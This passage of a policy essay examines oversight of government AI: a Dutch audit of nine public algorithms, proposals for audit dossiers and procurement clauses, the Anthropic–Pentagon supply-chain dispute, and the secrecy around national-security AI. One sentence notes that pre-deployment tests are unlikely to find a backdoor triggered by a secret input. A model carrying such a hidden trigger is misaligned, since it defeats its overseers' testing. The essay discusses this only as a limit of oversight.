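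| Benefits office | Helps assess claims for housing benefit | Failed: weak IT controls |
| Social insurance bank | Helps assess state pension claims | Failed: weak IT controls |
| Police | Forecasts where and when crime is likely | Failed: no checks for bias, no privacy assessment |
| Migration directorate | Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Failed: outsourced without clear responsibilities |
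| Identity data office | Checks the quality of passport photos | Failed: supplier's system a black box, no privacy assessment |

The most common fault, found at six organisations, was not knowing whether only authorised staff could open or change the algorithm and its data. At the benefits office, someone without authority might therefore have altered a rule that decides who gets housing benefit.

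The auditors saw most of the models and could broadly explain how they worked. Seven of the nine were technically simple, and neither of the two complex ones made decisions by itself. The audit is therefore good evidence that an outsider can assess a simple system mainly from documents, but weaker evidence that this would work for a large neural network. The passport photo checker was the closest of the nine to a closed system. The identity data office had bought it under a contract with little detail about the algorithm, so the office did not know which features of a photo the software used. Neither the office nor the auditors could tell whether it rejected people of some nationalities more often.

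The Court could not rule out discrimination in several of the other systems either, because most organisations had never checked for it and the auditors did not test for it themselves. The paired tests or group comparisons described earlier could have filled this gap. The audit also covered only nine systems. At that rate, the Court would need 14 audits to examine the 120 AI systems the Dutch government regularly used in 2024.

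### After the audit

The state secretary for digitisation asked the departments' own information and privacy officers whether the six algorithms that had failed could responsibly stay in use while the organisations fixed them. The officers assured her that they could. Several of the organisations rejected some of the Court's conclusions, and the Court called the replies from the police and the migration directorate worrying.

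In answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2022), the Dutch lower house, the government objected, with some justification, that the Court had applied general data protection law to the police, who are subject to a separate law. The police had concluded that their own law did not require a privacy assessment for the crime forecasts. This may excuse the missing assessment, but it does not explain why nobody had checked the forecasts for bias.

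The police later dropped the forecasting system without announcing it, and the newspaper NRC reported this in February 2026. When an MP asked why, the justice minister replied that the system no longer met current standards and that fixing it was not worth the effort (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid El Abassi*, 2026). He conceded that its practical value had been unclear, although the police had used it for ten years. He did not mention the 2022 audit, so it is uncertain how much the audit contributed to the decision.

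The minister also said that the police had received no reports of actual discrimination, only expressions of concern from groups such as Amnesty International. The lack of reports is weak evidence that no discrimination occurred, because residents could not tell when the police had sent more officers to their street because of a forecast.

Security has also remained a problem. In December 2026 the Court reported that government data registers were not resilient enough against disruption and misuse (Algemene Rekenkamer, *Rijksoverheid beschermt persoonlijke data Nederlandse burgers en bedrijven onvoldoende*, 2026). The study did not examine algorithms, but a model that relies on these registers can produce wrong results if someone tampers with the data.

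### A dossier for the courts

Courts can force a government to act, whereas a committee or an auditor can only recommend, as the end of Robodebt showed. But few judges can evaluate a complex model, and an agency's written explanations may not reflect what produced a decision. Caputo proposes that judges instead check whether the agency properly audited its system.

Each agency would keep a "Model and System Dossier" for any AI that it relies on to make rules or decide cases. It would describe:

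- what the system does, what human reviewers may change and how often they do so;
- where the data came from, and how accurate the system is for different groups;
- the results of stress tests and the plan for monitoring the system in use;
- what explanations the system can give, and their known weaknesses;
- every change to the system, and the officials responsible for it;
- anything a supplier keeps secret, and why.

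If the agency significantly changed the system, it would have to update the dossier, announce the change and explain its expected effects. Caputo would judge significance by how the change affects outcomes, the factors behind them and particular groups, and by whether it alters the system's basic design. Suppose the benefits agency lowered its model's threshold from 85 to 80, and the model then flagged 10,000 claims a year instead of 7,000. The agency would have to announce the new threshold because 3,000 more people a year would face an investigation, even though no law had changed.

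If the agency kept a proper dossier, tested its system and had independent auditors confirm that it met the standards, courts would presume that the technical side of its decisions was reasonable. Caputo calls this "deference to audit". A claimant could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the agency's tests had missed, but not just by arguing that AI is untrustworthy.

Unlike the inventories, this arrangement gives agencies a reason to keep good records. The Small Business Administration failed to publish its inventory for years with no obvious consequence, whereas an agency without a dossier would face more sceptical judges. A dossier could also have exposed the Dutch risk model early, because it would have had to list nationality among the data. It would have helped less with Robodebt, where the fault was legal. Because the deference covers only technical matters, judges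 would still have decided whether averaging was lawful, but only after someone brought a case.

The proposal depends heavily on who does the auditing. Caputo suggests giving the work to units inside each agency, to the GAO and inspectors general, and to a central office that would review high-impact systems, perhaps within the president's budget office. Only the GAO belongs to the legislature. An administration that controlled both the audit standards and most of the auditors could set an easy test, pass it and claim deference from the courts. Letting the GAO approve the standards would reduce that risk, though the GAO would need more technical staff.

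Claimants would also find it hard to use the dossier. Someone who has lost her benefits is unlikely to spot a weakness in an error table, and her claim may be too small to justify paying for an expert. A legal aid organisation could do the analysis once and use it for thousands of clients, if courts let its experts see what the supplier wants to keep secret. Caputo would allow this under a confidentiality order.

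He accepts that the scheme could become another layer of paperwork. He writes that it works only if auditing costs grow more slowly than the systems' complexity, which could happen if, for example, one evaluation covers many thousands of decisions.

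## Can a government buyer impose what an overseer cannot see?

The dossier Caputo proposes requires facts that often only the supplier has. A government can obtain them most easily before it signs the contract. A procurement condition, a contract term that a public buyer insists on before buying, could have let the Dutch identity data office and its auditors find out how the passport photo checker judged a photo.

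### What a contract adds to the law

A statute binds only the companies it defines, from the date it takes effect. The EU's logging duties for high-risk systems, for example, don't start until December 2027. But a benefits agency that buys a fraud model can require logs from the first day, whatever the company's size and wherever it is based, because the company wants the agency's money. The agency doesn't need a new law or proof that the model is dangerous.

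The company can also refuse the terms, and an agency with only one bidder may have to give way. Usually only the parties to a contract can enforce it, so if the company promised the logs to the agency, neither a claimant nor the state auditor can sue for them. An agency that has told ministers how much the model saves also has little reason to look for faults.

A contract condition therefore helps an overseer only if it makes the company hand over something specific that she can get without relying on the agency's goodwill and can check against another record. A promise to "ensure fairness" gives her nothing to examine. If the company has to deliver the score and model version for every claim each month, she can compare that list with the bank's record of payments.

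### A contract for the benefits agency

The agency's contract might contain the seven clauses below. The last column shows similar-looking wording that a company's lawyers could propose instead, which would give an overseer much less.

| Clause | Wording that produces evidence | Wording that empties it |
|---|---|---|
| Test results before payment | The agency pays once the model passes on 5,000 past claims that the company has never seen | The company certifies that it has tested the model |
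| Logs | The agency owns the logs and receives them weekly in an open format | The company provides logs on reasonable request, for a fee |
| Right to audit | The agency, the state auditor and their experts may inspect records and question staff | The agency may audit once a year, except for trade secrets |
| Changes and incidents | The company gives 30 days' notice of a new version, with access to test it, and reports incidents within 72 hours | The company gives notice of material changes |
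| Limits on use | The model may refer claims to an investigator but not stop payments, and the company may not reuse claimants' data | The parties use the system responsibly |
| Suspension | The agency may switch the model off at any time and pays nothing while it is off | The agency may suspend after the company has had 90 days to fix a proven fault |
| Exit | The agency keeps its data, settings and documents, and a neutral third party holds a working copy of every version | The company assists with the transition at its standard rates |

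The test records how the model performed when the agency accepted it, so the auditor can later check whether its performance has changed. The test should measure more than overall accuracy. If 2 per cent of claims are fraudulent, a model that flags nobody is right 98 per cent of the time and would pass a requirement of 95 per cent accuracy. The agency should specify what share of flags must be correct, how much fraud the model may miss, and how far these rates may differ between groups.

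If the agency owns the logs, it can show them to a court without asking the company first. The company should also send the root of each log directly to the state auditor, so that she doesn't depend on the agency for it.

Only the audit clause can reveal what the company knew, because it covers internal tests and interviews with engineers. An ordinary audit clause gives rights only to the buyer, so this one has to name the state auditor and bind the company's subcontractors. A company can agree to these terms and still ask for 60 days' warning, a veto over the auditor's experts, or a confidentiality agreement that keeps the auditor's findings from parliament.

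Disputes about notice are usually about what counts as a "material" change. Suppose a new version flags 10,000 claims a year, as the old one did, but 2,000 of them belong to different people. The company could call the change immaterial because the total is the same. A numerical trigger is harder to evade. For example, the contract could require notice of any update that moves more than 1 per cent of a stored set of test claims across the threshold for flagging.

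An auditor can compare the log with a limit on use, though the limit reveals nothing by itself. If payments stop before any investigator has opened the case, someone has broken the rule. The agency, which won't report itself, is as likely to be at fault as the company.

The right to suspend the model is of little use if the agency can no longer manage without it. The agency could test whether it still can by switching the model off for two weeks a year. The exit clause matters for auditing as well as for the budget, because a stored copy of version 3.2 lets auditors rerun an old decision after the company has lost the contract or gone out of business.

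A supplier can create dependence through its prices without breaking any contract clause. Anthropic first offered its Claude models to US federal agencies for $1 per user. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reports that agencies have had to deal with their dependence on such promotional prices. The replacement deal, announced in October 2026, charges by usage at a 40 per cent discount, and analysts warn that usage-based costs are hard to predict.

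### The American rules

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, sets purchasing policy for federal agencies. In April 2025 it issued two memoranda on AI, including M-25-21, which covers how agencies use AI. According to the National Law Review, M-25-21 requires human oversight and a way for people to appeal for "high-impact" systems, and agencies must stop using any such system that doesn't meet the minimum requirements.

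Vought's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), the companion memorandum on purchasing (M-25-22), requires contracts to let the agency evaluate a system regularly, on data that resembles real use and that the vendor cannot see. This is a sensible defence against a vendor that builds its model to pass a known test. But the agency may instead let the vendor do the testing, if the agency watches closely and gets results detailed enough to reproduce "if practicable". Contracts must also protect against lock-in, but agencies need only consider requiring notice of new features.

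Under M-25-22, a vendor may not prohibit an agency from sharing the vendor's testing methods or results internally. The memorandum does not similarly protect disclosure outside the agency. The Government Accountability Office has its own legal right to agency records, but claimants and journalists must rely on freedom of information law, which protects trade secrets.

The definition of "high-impact" also gives agencies some discretion. It covers AI whose output is the "primary basis" for a decision with a significant effect on, for example, someone's access to government services. The benefits agency could argue that its investigators' findings are the primary basis for stopping a payment, and that the score only decides whose bank statements they read. Claimants might dispute this, since 7,000 of them a year wait for money the agency owes them.

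In December 2025 OMB added M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It implements President Trump's order against "woke AI" and requires that the large language models agencies buy be truthful and ideologically neutral. At a minimum, agencies must request four things:

- the developer's policy on acceptable use;
- a summary of the model, the system or its data, known as a "card";
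- guides for users;
- a way for users to report bad outputs.

Developers already publish much of this. An agency that wants more can ask for the standing instructions given to the model, the results of bias tests, and any changes a reseller has made. OMB advises that, where practicable, agencies avoid demanding a model's weights. It also acknowledges that an agency buying through a reseller may learn only what the developer chooses to share.

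M-26-04 is firmer about consequences. Agencies should state that the disclosures are material to payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. If a vendor lies, such a term may also expose it to a claim under the False Claims Act, which provides for triple damages and lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf. An engineer who knows that a reported test never took place could then sue even if the agency would rather not.

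Lawfare published a critique objecting that M-26-04 lets vendors evaluate themselves and gives existing contracts "a free pass". The first objection is fair, but the second is overstated, because under the memorandum agencies should amend existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. The memorandum lapses in December 2027 unless OMB renews it.

The newest rule is a standard clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies buy from. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the final text, which took effect on 19 October 2026. The government may run automated tests of a language model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and may suspend its use at any time. The contractor must report within seven calendar days any change that materially weakens safeguards, increases bias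 or degrades performance. If the seven days run from the change itself, an agency with 200,000 claims a year could process about 3,800 of them with a worse model before learning of the change.

Notice alone gives a buyer little time to act. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, praises the clause for combining notice with buyer-run tests and access to the replacement model. The clause also overrides any conflicting terms of service, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), so a supplier can't undo it with a licence an employee accepts by clicking a button.

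Industry weakened other parts of the clause during two rounds of comment. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explained that the June draft would have passed duties down to everyone in the supply chain, including developers with no direct contract. The final version reaches only subcontractors that handle government data. A developer that licenses its model to a reseller and never touches the data may escape these duties, although it knows the most about the model. GSA also limited how much a contractor that loses a contract for cause must pay towards removing the system, to 25 per cent of the order. On a $2 million order, the agency would pay any removal costs above $500,000.

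The clause covers only language models and products built on them. If the benefits agency were American, the clause would cover the chatbot on its website but not its fraud-scoring model.

### European and Canadian rules

The European Union's model clauses for public buyers of AI grew out of contract terms that the city of Amsterdam developed for its own suppliers. The latest version, from March 2025, has a full set for high-risk systems and a lighter set for others. The full set largely turns the AI Act's requirements into promises by the supplier, including promises on risk management, technical documentation, automatic logging and human oversight. It also covers audits and help with explaining the system to the people it affects.

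Buyers can use these clauses now, so a European benefits agency could write the Act's logging duties into its contract well before they become law. But the clauses are voluntary, and they leave payment, acceptance, liability and intellectual property to the rest of the contract. A supplier could accept every model clause and still cap its liability at a trivial sum elsewhere in the contract.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, binds most federal departments. Before using a system to make or support decisions about people, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels, and publish the result. Higher levels require more outside review and more human involvement. The Treasury Board, which issued the directive, also required a department that licensed a proprietary system to obtain and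 keep every released version, and to retain the right to test it and to let outside parties audit it. The requirement to keep every version is close to the opposite of OMB's advice about weights, and it would let a Canadian auditor rerun an old decision.

### Compliance and waivers

Less is known about whether agencies follow these rules than about what the rules require. In Canada, researchers at Western University counted about 300 automated tools in the federal government in 2024, when departments had published only about 20 impact assessments. Many of the tools probably fell outside the directive because they didn't support decisions about people, so the gap doesn't measure violations. But outsiders couldn't tell which tools should already have had a published assessment.

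American agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules for memorandum M-26-04. On 8 May, about eight weeks late, the Department of Energy (2026) sent its contracting staff a letter implementing the memorandum. The GSA clause is too recent for anyone to know how contractors are applying it.

Under M-25-21, an agency's chief AI officer may also waive a minimum safeguard for a particular system after finding in writing that the safeguard would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical work. Agencies must report waivers to OMB and disclose them publicly, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. A published waiver is useful to an auditor because it identifies which safeguard was waived and who waived it, though that official works for the agency that wants to use the system.

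Exceptions were common under the previous rules. The 2024 inventories recorded extensions of up to a year for 206 systems that affected people's safety or rights, more than half of all such systems that agencies had identified. A low number of waivers today would be hard to interpret, since an agency needs a waiver only for systems it classifies as high-impact. Agencies classified only about one in eight of the uses in their 2025 inventories that way, so an auditor would learn more by checking a sample of the rest than by reading the waivers.

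### When the supplier sets the limits

Suppliers also use contracts to restrict their customers. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for them allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, asked for a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

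The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what followed. On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. In early March, the Department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

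One of them, section 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or maliciously subvert a national security system. Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation under it was unlawful. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a hearing beforehand and acted arbitrarily. The day after the formal designation, the Department's chief negotiator, Emil Michael, had told Anthropic by email that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin also found that the Department had dropped its original claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. The company cannot see the Department's prompts, and it cannot change or shut down a deployed model.

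The other designation rests on a 2018 supply chain security law, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority opinion, which held that the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, with or without bad intent. The test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Even without a switch to turn off Claude, Anthropic decides how to train its successors, and the court reasoned that the Department could not keep using an old model forever.

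The two courts applied different laws, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of hers. They disagreed more directly about motive. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, while the appeals court attributed the exclusion it reviewed to the company's refusal of a contract term. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the 2018 law required deception or subversion and did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

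Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear it, because since 2018 the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. Civilian agencies can buy Claude at the October discount. GSA's first draft clause, in March, also included a right to use AI "for any lawful Government purpose", but the agency removed it in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

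### A check on the state, or a private veto

In defending Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Department that the model was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. A developer is well placed to know this, and a buyer who can't examine the model should want to hear it. Amodei also argued that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible, so a use could be lawful and still threaten democracy. The Department did not have to accept Anthropic's terms. It could buy from someone else, and Amodei offered to help it switch.

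Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In a democracy, voters choose the government that commands the armed forces, and Congress and the courts decide what is lawful. Nobody elected Anthropic's executives, and no parliamentary committee can remove them. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the conservative America First Policy Institute, argues that the Department cannot plan around a critical supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses. Michael said Anthropic had proposed in December 2025 that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. If so, a commander might have had to wait for the company's answer during an operation. The objection also extends beyond these two limits, since another company could refuse uses that most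 voters support.

"Veto" is a poor description of the limits, which were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Department used Claude, so the Department could have broken them without Anthropic knowing. This made them a weak check on the state, with the same defect as a benefits contract that forbids automatic refusals but gives nobody access to the logs. When an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in an operation abroad, the Department took the question as a sign that the company might cut off its software.

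Future versions are a more serious concern. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" during argument in May. The Department and its cloud providers test every new version before using it, and Lin noted that the government never explained why this was not enough. One possible reason is that tests are unlikely to find a backdoor that responds only to a secret trigger. But that is true of every closed model the Department buys, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than the others. The government therefore had to argue that Anthropic deserved less trust than other suppliers, and a company's open refusal of a contract term is weak evidence that it would secretly sabotage its product.

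The penalty may also affect what other suppliers disclose. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. A company in that position has less reason to tell the Department that its model is unfit for a task. A buyer needs that information and often can't get it by testing.

A supplier's refusal protects the public only until a competitor agrees to do the work. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. If Congress agrees with the two limits, it can write them into law, so that they bind the Department whichever company it buys from, and require reports on compliance. If it disagrees, it can say so publicly and answer to voters.

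## What happens to oversight when the system is secret?

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon became public because the company spoke out and then sued. Most military and intelligence uses of AI get no such attention because governments classify them.

Suppose an intelligence service buys a version of the benefits agency's model and uses it to score 200,000 travellers a year for links to terrorism. When the benefits agency confused two women with the same name, it found out because the claimant noticed that her money had stopped and appealed. A traveller in the same position would probably never learn that she had a score. She might be refused a visa without knowing why, and the mistake could stay in her file for years.

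### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former National Security Council lawyer, calls secret government AI a "double black box". The outer box is government secrecy, and the inner one is the model.

Secrecy weakened oversight long before AI. A government that hides its sources and technology from adversaries must also hide them from its own public, which then relies on substitutes who may see some of the secrets, such as legislators, judges, government lawyers and inspectors general. In *The Double Black Box*, a Just Security essay outlining her book of the same name, Deeks explains that these substitutes already struggle. Congressional committees have few staff and limited expertise, and judges largely defer to the executive. In *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*, Handrinos (2026) reports from a lecture by Deeks that members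 of Congress also depend on the executive for their information, and that courts must wait for someone to bring a case. The traveller can't sue over a score she doesn't know about, and journalists see only what officials release or somebody leaks.

An inscrutable model also weakens oversight by insiders. Even an honest official can't tell a committee why the model singled out a traveller if she doesn't know herself. In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book, Patel (2025) writes that government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind a model, especially if a contractor trained it. Engineers may also settle legal questions without a lawyer noticing. In the podcast interview *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), Deeks describes an experiment in which 52 programmers, in three groups, wrote software to enforce a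 speed limit. One group followed the letter of the law, another its intent, and the third a detailed specification. Given the same driving data, the groups' programs issued very different numbers of tickets, partly because the programmers had to decide whether three seconds of speeding counted. An engineer has far more room to interpret a phrase like "links to terrorism" than a speed limit.

Deeks concludes that outsiders who might examine the model have no access to it, and that even insiders with access can't fully explain it. Secrecy also limits what each insider can see. For example, a Justice Department lawyer with clearance for a case about nuclear secrets can't look into an unrelated counterterrorism programme.

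Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who interviewed Deeks, objected that people also give false reasons for their decisions. Deeks replied that Congress can at least keep questioning a person. Another law professor, Martin Lederman, asked whether AI that is generally accurate is fundamentally different from the secret techniques intelligence agencies already use, according to Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks’s New Book, The Double Black Box*. His doubt is reasonable for simple models. Most of the algorithms that the Netherlands Court of Audit examined were simple, and a statistician with clearance could probably assess a similarly simple intelligence model. Secrecy is the only obstacle in such cases, and a legal right of access would remove it.

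### The exemptions

The laws that might provide a right of access mostly exclude national security. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by governments or private contractors. Because the exclusion is limited to those purposes, the Act would apply if the police used the traveller model to look for ordinary criminals. It would not apply to an intelligence service using the same software only for national security, though national law may still impose duties.

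The US Office of Management and Budget's AI rules exclude national security systems, which are mainly those used for intelligence, cryptology, military command and weapons. Agencies therefore leave these systems out of their public inventories.

In October 2024, the Biden administration issued separate rules for such systems alongside a memorandum called NSM-25. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) reproduces the text. The rules prohibited some uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. They presumed others to be "high-impact", including any system that labels someone a suspected terrorist in a way that could affect that person's liberty or immigration status. The service would have had to assess the traveller model's risks, test it in realistic conditions, compare its accuracy across demographic groups and, where practicable,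 have someone outside the development team evaluate it. The rules told agencies to notify their own employees when AI contributed to an adverse decision about their jobs, but did not require them to notify people whom a system labelled a threat.

An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of the minimum safeguards for up to a year at a time. Agencies had to send their yearly inventory of high-impact systems to the president's national security adviser, not to Congress. The public was entitled to little more than the number of waivers, the categories of use that agencies had added to the lists, and unclassified versions of some annual reports.

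These rules no longer apply. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". It gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a new governance policy and a classified annex. As of early December, no public version of the policy appears to exist, and outsiders can't tell whether the annex is finished.

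The memorandum prohibits "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties. A ban on unlawful surveillance adds little, since the law already forbids it. The privacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that agencies get almost no instructions on how to protect rights. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, is more favourable in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. He credits the memorandum with requiring both speed and safeguards, but he thinks Congress should set the limits in law.

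### What classification leaves of each method

| Method | What survives | Who can use it | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs and decision records | Everything the service writes down | Inspectors and committee staff with clearance | Comparison with records kept by banks, tribunals and the people affected |
| Black-box tests | Paired tests and comparisons between groups | The service's own testers, and outsiders only if the service admits them | Publication, and repetition by other researchers |
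| Outside auditors | Inspection on secure premises | A small number of people with clearance | A wide choice of auditors, and the public's chance to judge their evidence |
| Registers | A classified inventory, perhaps with a public total | Officials, and committees if a law entitles them to it | Discovery by journalists and the people affected |
| Contracts | Every clause | The agency and its supplier | Scrutiny by other buyers, claimants and the press |
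| Whistleblowing | Confidential reports to an inspector general or intelligence committee | Employees and contractors with clearance | Legal protection for taking classified material to the press |

Tamper-evident logs work almost as well when the system is classified. Every night the service could send the root hash of its log to a court that has no access to the records themselves, and years later an inspector with clearance could check the records against it. Zero-knowledge proofs could show that the service had used an approved model. But neither method would reveal that the service had scored a traveller without logging it, and an inspector has few outside records to search for such cases.

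Testing is difficult because few outcomes are known. Suppose 20 of the 200,000 travellers have terrorist links, and the model flags 10,000 people, including all 20. Then 99.8 per cent of its flags are wrong. The benefits agency's investigators can usually establish whether a claimant had undeclared wages, but an intelligence officer may never learn whether a flagged traveller was harmless or had hidden the links. An auditor inside the service would therefore struggle to measure the error rate. She could still change one traveller's nationality in the data and see whether the score changed, because a paired test doesn't require knowing who the terrorists are.

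Contracts remain enforceable, but mainly for the buyer's benefit. NSPM-11 tells agencies to make sure, through contract clauses or otherwise, that no company can disable or materially change a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Such a clause protects the agency from its supplier, but it helps an oversight committee only if the committee can obtain the contract and the test results.

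Whistleblowers also depend on the officials who pass on their reports. An employee of a US intelligence agency can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The director then has seven days to send it to Congress. In 2019 the intelligence community's inspector general judged a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine to be credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it for weeks. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April. AI could make reporting even riskier. At the Virginia panel described by Law Weekly, Rozenshtein warned that a president could use it to monitor whether workers throughout the executive branch follow his priorities.

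### Overseers with clearance

The US Senate and House each set up an intelligence committee in the 1970s, after investigations into abuses by the intelligence agencies. Members can see classified material because of their office, and their staff hold clearances. The committees question officials in closed hearings and write the bills that authorise the agencies' spending.

For the most sensitive operations, the president may limit notice to the party leaders in each chamber and on each committee, eight members in all. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, attended a restricted briefing on a secret surveillance programme. He wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the programme without consulting staff or counsel. A member briefed on a neural network under the same rules would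 depend even more on the experts those rules exclude.

Full committee investigations go deeper, but the agency may still control where and how investigators read its records. Senate staff read more than six million pages of CIA records on detention and interrogation at a CIA facility, on computers the CIA supplied. In 2014 the agency's inspector general found that CIA employees had improperly searched the part of the network reserved for the committee. The committee published a summary of its report later that year, but the full report remains classified.

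Inspectors general can follow a system for years, which congressional committees rarely do. But the CIA's director can stop an investigation by the agency's inspector general to protect vital national security interests, and must then explain the decision to the intelligence committees.

The Dutch oversight body, the CTIVD, has stronger access. It reviews the country's civilian and military intelligence services, the AIVD and MIVD, and does its own research in their computer systems. It did so for *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026), which examines bulk datasets, large collections of data mostly about people and organisations that the services are not investigating and never will. Investigators also read internal policies and approvals, questioned the services, and chose some datasets for closer study based on risk. Bulk datasets can be used in automated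 analysis, and the CTIVD warned that AI could make their use more effective and more intrusive.

They found that staff had been able to open restricted datasets without valid authorisation, which was unlawful. The services had discovered and reported most of these cases themselves. Some departments also broke the law by using bulk datasets for supporting work without applying the legal safeguards. The services say this kind of work includes improving models.

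The logs showed who had searched for which data, but often not whether that person had permission at the time, because the rules had changed or the employee had moved to another department. They also did not show whether the person used the data after looking it up. A reader of claim 118204 would recognise this gap, although the benefits agency's record avoids the first fault by storing the threshold in force on the day.

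The CTIVD found no sign of improper algorithms in the datasets it studied closely. That is limited reassurance, because the CTIVD looked at only a few datasets and did not measure any model's accuracy. But its report shows that an overseer can publish useful findings about a secret service. The report has no classified version or annex and includes every unlawful act the investigators found, although it describes some working methods in general terms.

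The interior and defence ministers accepted most of the recommendations, including better logging, though they said the level of detail would depend on what was technically feasible (Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties en Minister van Defensie, 2026). They rejected a framework for deciding when the services should assess several datasets together. In their view, the rules require a separate judgement of each dataset, and a joint assessment would very probably put nearly harmless data under heavy restrictions. The refusal matters for AI because a model can combine sources. A list of telephone numbers and a list of flight bookings may each reveal little, but together they can show who travels with whom. The CTIVD has a binding say over extending the use of certain bulk datasets, but it can't force the ministers to accept this recommendation.

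In Britain, judges known as judicial commissioners review the most intrusive surveillance warrants before they take effect, and their office inspects the agencies. But they learned only in 2019, when MI5 told them, that the security service had serious problems with storing and deleting data. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the failings dated back to late 2014. The commissioners had clearance to see the systems but did not know where to look. The CTIVD reduces that risk by running its own searches, though the Dutch services also had to report most of the access violations themselves.

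### Deeks's remedies

Deeks's main proposal is a statute modelled on the US covert action law, which requires the president to approve each covert action in a written finding and the executive to keep the intelligence committees informed. Her statute would require the president to approve the riskiest national security uses of AI, on the advice of several agencies and their lawyers, and then notify Congress. If the traveller model qualified, the president could not later deny knowing about it, and the committees would not have to depend on a leak to learn of it.

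Patel thinks reports to Congress would improve on current practice, but she doubts that the covert action model fits. It is built around separate, identifiable actions, whereas an AI system may run all day in the background. Suppose the president approves the traveller model in January, and the service retrains it in March and lowers its threshold in June. The statute would have to specify which change needs a new signature. A numerical trigger like the one in the benefits agency's contract would work here too.

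If Congress can't agree on such a statute, Deeks wants it to at least require regular reports on national security AI, as it already does for offensive cyber operations. Patel asks whether members would need inventories, case studies or simulations to understand the reports, and whether they and their staff have the expertise. Deeks proposes a joint committee on AI, with a permanent staff and a subcommittee on national security, to provide that expertise. But the committee wouldn't give members the will to use it, and Deeks and Patel both acknowledge that members who agree on the need to beat China may not want to slow the agencies down.

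Rozenshtein raised a deeper objection, that all these measures open the outer box, the secrecy around the system, but not the inner one, the model itself. Deeks conceded in the interview with Rozenshtein and colleagues that oversight would probably not reach the model directly. She expects an indirect effect, because officials who know that a committee will ask why the system chose one target over another have a reason to obtain systems that can explain the choice. She acknowledges that the explanation may be false. She also suggests withholding money until the system reaches a stated level of accuracy, which doesn't depend on explanations. Congress did something similar in 2003 with CAPPS II, another system for scoring travellers, though in that case the agency had to show results to auditors who could publish them.

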